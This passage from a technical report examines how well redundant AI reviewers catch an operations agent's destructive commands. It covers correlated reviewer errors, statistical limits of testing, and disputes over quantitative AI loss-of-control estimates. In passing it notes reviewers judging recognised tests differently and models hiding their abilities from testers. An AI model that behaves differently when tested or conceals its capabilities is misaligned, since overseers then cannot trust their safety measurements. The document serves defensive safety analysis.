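Much of this advantage comes from the design of the experiment. The direct path carried a copy of the evidence from before the damage, so the fault could not reach it. When the fault occurred earlier, before the worker had produced any evidence, the arrangements differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. In some tasks, a run also counted as a failure if required evidence was missing, even when the answer was right. The study therefore shows how much an unaffected path can help, but gives little indication of how often a real second path would remain unaffected. In a follow-up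 experiment on ways to recover lost evidence, recovery failed whenever the same fault reached every path.

Shortened messages were the hardest kind of damage to notice. They still looked valid, so 76.2% of the failures they caused gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, compared with 20.7% for all kinds of damage together. Wang and colleagues cite the 20.7% figure as a share of failures across 29,000 executions, but Zhou and colleagues calculated it from the 8,335 failures with complete detection records. A missing message often stops the work, but a reviewer that receives 1,000 rows out of 11,000 has no reason to stop. The connector should therefore report the total number of rows along with the rows it sends.

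A human approver who sees the actual command and its effects is limited mainly by attention. In an experiment by Dinithi Dissanayake and colleagues, summarised by Wang and colleagues, 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change. If the gate sent a person only permanent deletions, and there were 5,000 a year, the approver would see about 20 per working day, which is manageable.

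### What diversity bought in two programming experiments

Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment and also measured the benefit of redundancy. They found 429 coincident failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and used each to generate one program from the original specification. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

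The 48 programs failed on an average of 387 inputs each. The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and took a majority vote in each. The groups failed on an average of 131 inputs, and 68% of them never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Much of the improvement in the average came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures.

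Voting could not remove the mistakes that many programs shared. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them. If two programs in a group of three made this mistake, they outvoted the third. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same coding tool failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55% of those from different tools.

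Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 competition problems selected for medium difficulty, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed three basic tests. For the average problem, 65.9% of pairs of the remaining programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 71.8% of pairs did.

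A majority vote among three programs raised average reliability, the share of cases in which every test passed, from 0.88 to 0.90, and a vote among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were 43% and 44% of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups from a single model achieved only 27% of that possible gain with three programs and 24% with five, compared with 44% at either size for groups from different models. Language mattered less (37% for groups in one language, 44% for mixed groups), and prompt style hardly mattered (41% or 42%, against 44%).

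The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same underlying fault. Two reviewers could likewise look diverse in a small test because they miss different commands, yet share a misunderstanding that makes both miss many others.

These results apply only partly to the review of an agent's actions. Each program had to give an exact, checkable answer to a written problem, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether a command does what the company wants, which nobody has fully written down. Nogueira and colleagues argue that short, well-specified problems are the best case for independence, so other work should show at least as much overlap. That is plausible when the overlap comes from an ambiguous requirement. But all the programs for a problem received the same input, while reviewers can use different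 sources, with one querying the database and another checking the approval system. The programming experiments could not measure the benefit of using different sources.

The experiments also used majority votes, whereas each of the company's reviewers has a veto, so the company cannot convert a rise from 0.88 to 0.91 into a joint miss rate. The ranking of the measures probably applies to the company better than the numbers do. If two reviewers run on the same model and read the same material, changing one reviewer's model will probably help more than rewording its instructions.

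### Choosing reviewers by their joint errors

A rule such as "use two vendors" is easy to follow, but it assumes that models from different vendors make different errors. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) argues for measuring how often reviewers approve the same bad change. It considers a group of AI validators that all prove their identity, answer on time and follow the voting procedure, but still approve something harmful. Security protocols that guard only against dishonest or broken participants would accept the result. The paper treats different models, prompts, tools and providers as possible ways to reduce shared errors, and credits a group for them only if measurements show a reduction.

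The paper proposes limits on how many validators approve the same harmful change and on how many fail to approve a good one. The group should exceed each limit only rarely. Suppose the company has five reviewers, none of them compromised. On 99% of destructive commands, at most two wrongly approve, and on 99% of harmless commands, at most one fails to approve. The company can then require three or four approvals. If a model update makes four reviewers approve the same destructive commands, the company would need to require five approvals. But it can count on only four for a harmless command, so no threshold would be both safe and workable. The paper outlines how to estimate the two limits.

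For two reviewers with vetoes, the joint miss rate is enough. Suppose the company tests three candidates on 1,000 destructive commands:

| Pair | Misses by each reviewer | Commands that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, from different vendors | 100 and 100 | 60 |
| A and C, from the same vendor | 100 and 150 | 20 |

The company would choose A and B under the vendor rule, but A and C are the better pair based on the measured errors, even though C is the weakest of the three. The company should then test the chosen pair on new commands, because ten candidates form 45 pairs and the one with the best results may have been partly lucky.

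When choosing a pair of models, a low joint miss rate is a more reliable guide than a low error correlation. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures and achieved the largest share of the gain that independence would allow (59% with three programs). But the most reliable pair was GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, whose individual programs were better to begin with.

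*Semantic Quorum Assurance* applies part of this approach. It estimates the correlation between each pair of validators from earlier decisions whose correctness is known, separately for each kind of work. Without such evidence, it treats validators from the same model family as highly correlated, up to a correlation of 1. The validators have read-only access to the system and specialised roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, some with a veto. In a test with 500 invented infrastructure changes, a single validator approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones, while the full system approved 0.3%.

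The improvement is impressive, but the system added votes, roles and vetoes as well as other models, so comparing it with a single validator does not show how much diversity contributed. The safety results also exclude ambiguous changes, on which several reviewers seem most likely to make mistakes together. He and Yu developed the system themselves, so an independent test would be valuable.

### False alarms, delay and complexity

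Two reviewers with vetoes stop more harmless work than one. If each wrongly blocks 1% of a million harmless commands a year, together they block 10,000 when their objections fully overlap and 20,000 when they never overlap. Reviewers that differ in what they miss may well differ in their false alarms too, so the pair that stops the most destructive commands may also raise the most false alarms. Staff clearing 20,000 false alarms a year will be tempted to approve them unread.

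He and Yu's panel added a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds per change, depending on the risk. At the higher figure, a migration with 200 commands that need separate review would take almost 14 minutes longer. The company could send only risky commands to the panel, but then the software that decides what is risky becomes a shared cause of failure, because no reviewer sees a destructive command that it labels as routine.

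Every added component needs maintenance and can fail in its own way. A second vendor means another contract, another credential and another company that sees the data. Malik and colleagues found that detailed permissions were harder to write. Their agents also act under the authority of a person who must be logged in, which is a problem when an incident happens at night.

### When one strong reviewer is better

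The company could use its limited budget and tolerance for false alarms on one strong reviewer instead of two. The single reviewer is safer if its miss rate is lower than the rate at which both reviewers in the pair miss the same problem.

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful commands, and their errors have the 0.39 correlation from the nine-judge study, 4.5% of harmful commands get past both. A single reviewer that misses 4% would be better, and it would need no software to combine verdicts. The fairest comparison holds false alarms equal. If the pair blocks 2% of harmless commands, the company should make the single reviewer stricter until it also blocks 2%, and then compare the misses.

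When a majority decides, weak reviewers can do harm by outvoting a strong one. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, no combination of models was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself and 0.97 in the best pair. Tunctürk and colleagues' test on chemical hazard statements was less conclusive. When they counted failures by substance instead of by run, the estimated ranges for the three-model vote and the best single model overlapped, so the test did not establish which was more reliable.

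If the company uses a single reviewer, an attacker has only one model to fool. The company may also underestimate the reviewer's miss rate if it measured that rate on another agent's commands.

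## What testing and probability estimates can establish

A company that tests its reviewers on its own agent's commands still has to decide how many tests are enough. A rare failure often requires impractically many, so the company has to estimate its probability another way or do without an estimate. Researchers disagree about whether such estimates are worth making.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

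If a barrier fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the company needs about 47,000 trials.

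The top event in the running example is far too rare to test directly. The company's target of 0.01 unrecoverable losses a year amounts to one loss in 100 million tasks. A direct test would take 300 million tasks without a loss, or 300 years of the agent's work.

A small test of ordinary tasks may not test the reviewers at all. The agent issues a destructive command in 1 task in 1,000, so 50 ordinary tasks have a 95% chance of containing none. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how models respond when a tool occasionally fails, had this problem. At the three lowest failure rates, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, no tool failed in any of the 90 sets of up to 50 trials. On a graph, these results would have looked the same as results from models that had stopped reacting to failures.

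Published results of zero need similar care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts depending on complexity. A reader can't simply use any of these counts as *n* in the formula. A developer that reports "0%" without a total may also have rounded down from 4 failures in 1,000. The paper took one result from each developer, so it doesn't show how common these practices are.

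### Testing two weak barriers together

The company can test the two AI reviewers together with far fewer trials. Out of 300 realistic destructive commands, both reviewers should miss about 3 if their failures are independent, and about 15 at the dependent rate of 4.9%.

Suppose the company decides beforehand to reject independence if both reviewers miss the same eight or more. If the reviewers are independent, it will wrongly reject independence about 1% of the time, and if the true joint rate is 4.9%, it will wrongly keep it about 2% of the time. If both miss the same 15, the 95% confidence interval for the joint rate is roughly 3% to 8%. With recovery failing 1 time in 100, that range means 0.3 to 0.8 unrecoverable losses a year.

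The company should also fix the number of commands in advance. If testers keep planting commands until the results look good, the simple formulas will give a bound that is too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a bound on unseen failures that adapts as results arrive, and warns that simpler bounds give no general guarantee when testers use the results to decide when to stop. The method assumes that testers can see everything the agent does. The paper leaves groups of agents that influence one another to future work, so its method would not cover agents that share a message board.

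### When a test applies to real work

A test supports a claim about deployment only if the planted commands resemble the agent's real ones. Suppose the test omits a kind of command that makes up 5% of the real destructive commands. If the reviewers jointly miss none of 300 planted commands, the upper bound on their joint miss rate is 1% for the kinds tested. Commands of the omitted kind might all be missed, so the overall upper bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Planting thousands more commands of the tested kinds would not bring that bound below 5%.

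The commands also have to differ from one another. If a program generates 300 of them from 30 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and 30 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

The model must stay the same too. If the company changes its agent's model every three months, each model issues only about 250 destructive commands in that time.

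Finally, the reviewers must not behave differently because they recognise a test. A reviewer that notices something artificial about the planted commands may judge them more strictly than real ones. The company can reduce this risk by mixing planted commands into normal work, with a separate block that stops them from running if both reviewers approve them.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the meaning of a clean test record can depend on an assumption about deployment. Suppose testers divide a dangerous task into four steps, start the agent ten times at the beginning of each step, and see it fail every time. They want to claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in deployment. If every failure sends the agent back to the start of the task, the record supports this claim for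 up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the claim for only 10. An operations agent that can leave notes for later tasks may be closer to the second case.

Both figures also require that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to complete a step in deployment than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this condition, and that holding on average is not enough. Suppose a hidden circumstance is present in 10% of deployments, and every attempt succeeds with it and fails without it. Each step tested alone then succeeds 10% of the time. Two steps in a row also succeed 10% of the time, but multiplying their separate rates would give 1%.

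### The case for numerical estimates

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to estimate risks that nobody can test directly. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and they have tried the method mainly on cyberattacks carried out with AI assistance. It has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
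2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each stage and the resulting damage.
3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, usually benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how a given benchmark result would change each value.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges.

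Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them.

Murray and colleagues give several reasons to prefer numerical risk estimates to verbal ones. Regulators can set a numerical limit and check whether it is met. The US aviation authority, for example, requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Readers can compare an AI risk with a better-known one and see which input causes most of the uncertainty. A numerical prediction is also much easier to refute than a prediction of "significant" damage. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and the damage hardly changes, its makers have to explain why.

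To check whether experts would notice bad numbers, the researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one person, and a reviewer who spots an implausible number can't necessarily supply the right one.

Their method can represent some dependence between events because it uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which one cause can affect several events. An attacker's skill, for example, can influence many stages of an attack. But the researchers left out some links to keep the calculation manageable, including any between the number of attackers and their chance of success. They also identify a source of error shared by all their estimates. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model hides them, every scenario that uses those test results will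 look too safe. The researchers expect this possibility to outweigh any other input once analysts include it.

Probabilistic risk assessment, common in the nuclear and aerospace industries, estimates how likely each path to an accident is and how severe the result would be. It often relies on known failure rates for components. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on these rates does not suit modern AI, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates and the system may fail in new ways. They therefore have assessors place each risk in a broad band, typically an order of magnitude wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice.

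Bands of that width would be fairly useful to the company. With protected backups, the estimates for every beta factor from 0 to 0.9 lay between 0.1 and 1 unrecoverable loss a year, all within one band. With the backups exposed, the estimate at a beta factor of 0.46 was 24.5, two bands higher. The company could not tell good pairs of reviewers from bad ones, but it would still see that the backups need protection.

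### A bow-tie with probabilities

A bow-tie analysis from June 2026 estimates the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It covers six threats, such as deceptive alignment and rapid self-improvement, and assigns each a probability of 10% to 20% before any barrier acts. Each threat has two or three preventive barriers, each with a 40% to 65% chance of failing. The analysis multiplies each threat's probability by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then adds the six results. The median total is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

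Little evidence supports most of the inputs. The analysis takes them from surveys, essays and reports, but according to its own notes, these sources often don't contain the figures used. For example, the 60% failure probability for sandboxing is based partly on accounts of role-playing games in which one person tried to persuade another to let an imaginary AI out.

The interval is also much too narrow. The simulation draws each input separately, so a high value for one threat tends to cancel a low value for another. But the experts could be too optimistic or too pessimistic about all six threats at once. In a sensitivity test that shifts the estimates for all six together, the result ranges from about 8.2% to 17.9%. Making the alignment techniques stronger or weaker produces a smaller range, from about 11.5% to 14.1%.

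Dependence between barriers could greatly change the risk estimate. The analysis assumes that barriers fail independently, with the stated caveat that this may underestimate the risk. With its central inputs, the total risk is 12.4%. If failures of the barriers against each threat overlapped as much as possible, so that the strongest barrier failed only when all the others did, the same inputs would give about 38%. If the failures overlapped as little as possible, the total would be zero. The published interval covers about 3 percentage points of this 0–38% range.

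The analysis also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 and concludes that the mitigating barriers would usually keep the harm small once control is lost. Its formula does not support that conclusion. The score is low mainly because it already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the central inputs give about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the analysis adds the scores of six different consequences.

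The diagram is still useful as a list of claims that others can dispute one at a time. A reader who thinks sandboxing fails 90% of the time can change that number and see how the result changes. But nobody knows enough to justify a figure as precise as 12.8%.

### The case against numerical estimates

Carlucci and colleagues considered SaferAI's approach for their study of loss of control but rejected it for three reasons. Analysts have no established way to divide a loss of control into measurable steps. No catastrophic loss of control has happened, so there is no historical frequency to start from. And tests of propensity, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, are still too immature to provide reliable inputs.

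In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) object more generally to the usual calculation of risk, which lists every harmful event, multiplies its frequency by its consequences and adds the results. The calculation is impractical if nobody can list the events, and an adversary who adapts will change the frequencies. They recommend strategies that work without probabilities and have collected more than 100 from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. For example, engineers make elevators stronger than any expected load requires, and software architects keep copies of important data in several places so that one event can't destroy all of them.

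Such strategies protect against causes that nobody has thought of, which no probability estimate can do. But the company cannot tell from a list of good strategies when to stop adding safeguards. Gutfraind and Bier admit that the strategies are hard to combine efficiently, because overlapping safeguards cost money and can create new failures, as they did in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They also expect analysts to rely more on probabilities as data accumulate, since estimates may then lead to cheaper protection.

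Gutfraind and Bier accept that probabilistic assessment is useful when the unwanted outcomes are clear and the main difficulty is estimating their probabilities. The running example is such a case. The company knows which outcome it fears, its agent issues about 1,000 destructive commands a year, and the company can plant more. Estimates of the probability that humans lose control by 2070 have none of these advantages.

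### Where the disagreement lies

The two sides overlap. Murray and colleagues thank Vicki Bier among their advisers, though they note that this does not imply her endorsement. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI co-wrote the study by Carlucci and colleagues and, with Murray and Wisakanto, the report by Jackson and colleagues on a workshop of 22 experts.

That report accepts much of the criticism. Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption it calls "rarely justified". Modelling the dependence is hard because the number of pairs grows quickly: five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45. Each pair may need another value that nobody can estimate well, so a more detailed model can look more accurate but be less reliable. Estimates for catastrophic risks also can't be checked, because there are no outcomes to compare them with. Many existing estimates may be only lower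 bounds, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios.

Jackson and colleagues nevertheless want more numerical models, because different decisions require different kinds of evidence. A company deciding which of three safeguards to buy first only needs to know how they rank. Two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the safeguards the same way. But a regulator needs an upper bound on the total risk before declaring a system safe enough to release, and a model that omits half the scenarios cannot provide one.

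This explains much of the dispute. Carlucci and colleagues' objections are strongest against using an estimate to show that a risk is below a threshold, a use Murray and colleagues hope for, and weaker against using it to compare safeguards. Even in comparisons, agreement between risk models is good evidence only if the models have different sources of error. Two risk models that assume reviewers fail independently will both overrate a second reviewer from the same model family, so their agreement would make the mistake more convincing.

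### One decision, with every input in doubt

Suppose the company is deciding whether to let the operations agent delete old backups. Its staff do this now, and handing it over would save them 500 hours a year.

On the earlier estimates, access to the backups would raise unrecoverable losses from 0.49 to 24.5 a year. The company would benefit overall only if each additional loss were equivalent to less than about 21 hours of work, which is far too low a figure for a permanent loss of customers' bookings. Someone who distrusts the estimates would still refuse access, on the principle that copies should be kept where one event cannot destroy them all.

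Suppose each input could be ten times too high or too low. The inputs are the number of destructive commands, how often both reviewers miss them, how often recovery with protected backups fails, and the chance that an agent with access also destroys the backups. That last chance is about 1 in 2 in the running example, so it could be anything from 1 in 20 to a certainty.

| Conclusion | Original estimate | Range if every input may be wrong by a factor of ten | Does it survive? |
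|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the backups increases losses | 50 times as many | 1.4 to 1,000 times as many | Yes |
| With access, the company misses its target of 0.01 losses a year | 24.5 a year | At least 0.025 a year | Yes |
| Without access, the company also misses its target | 0.49 a year | 0.00049 to 490 a year | No |
| Access matters more than the dependence between the reviewers | 50 times against 5 times | Access may matter as little as 1.4 times | No |

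The conclusion that access increases losses follows from the structure of the fault tree, whatever the probabilities are, because access adds a way for recovery to fail and removes none. The conclusion could be wrong only if access also made recovery more reliable, for instance because the agent repaired damaged backups.

The size of the increase is much less certain. If every input were ten times too pessimistic, access would cause only about 0.024 additional losses a year, and the company would break even if each loss took up about 21,000 hours of work. Some losses would take up less, so the company could no longer decide from the estimates alone. But it could save the same 500 hours with a small scheduled program that deletes backups after a fixed period and takes no instructions from the agent. It can therefore refuse the agent access without knowing any of the probabilities.

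The company needs better data to determine whether it meets its target without access, and some of that data is easy to collect. The number of restorations depends on the number of destructive commands and the reviewers' joint miss rate, so the company can count restorations instead of estimating those two inputs. Suppose it counts 49 in a year. If the failure rate of recovery is still uncertain by a factor of ten either way, the company should expect between 0.05 and 5 unrecoverable losses a year. Even the lower figure is five times the target, and the count leaves out any damage that nobody noticed.

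With 49 restorations a year, the company would meet its target only if recovery failed less than once in 4,900 attempts. To show this with drills, it would need about 14,700 successful restorations in a row, or about 40 a day for a year. It would do better to reduce the number of destructive commands that reach the database, because it could see within months whether that number had fallen.
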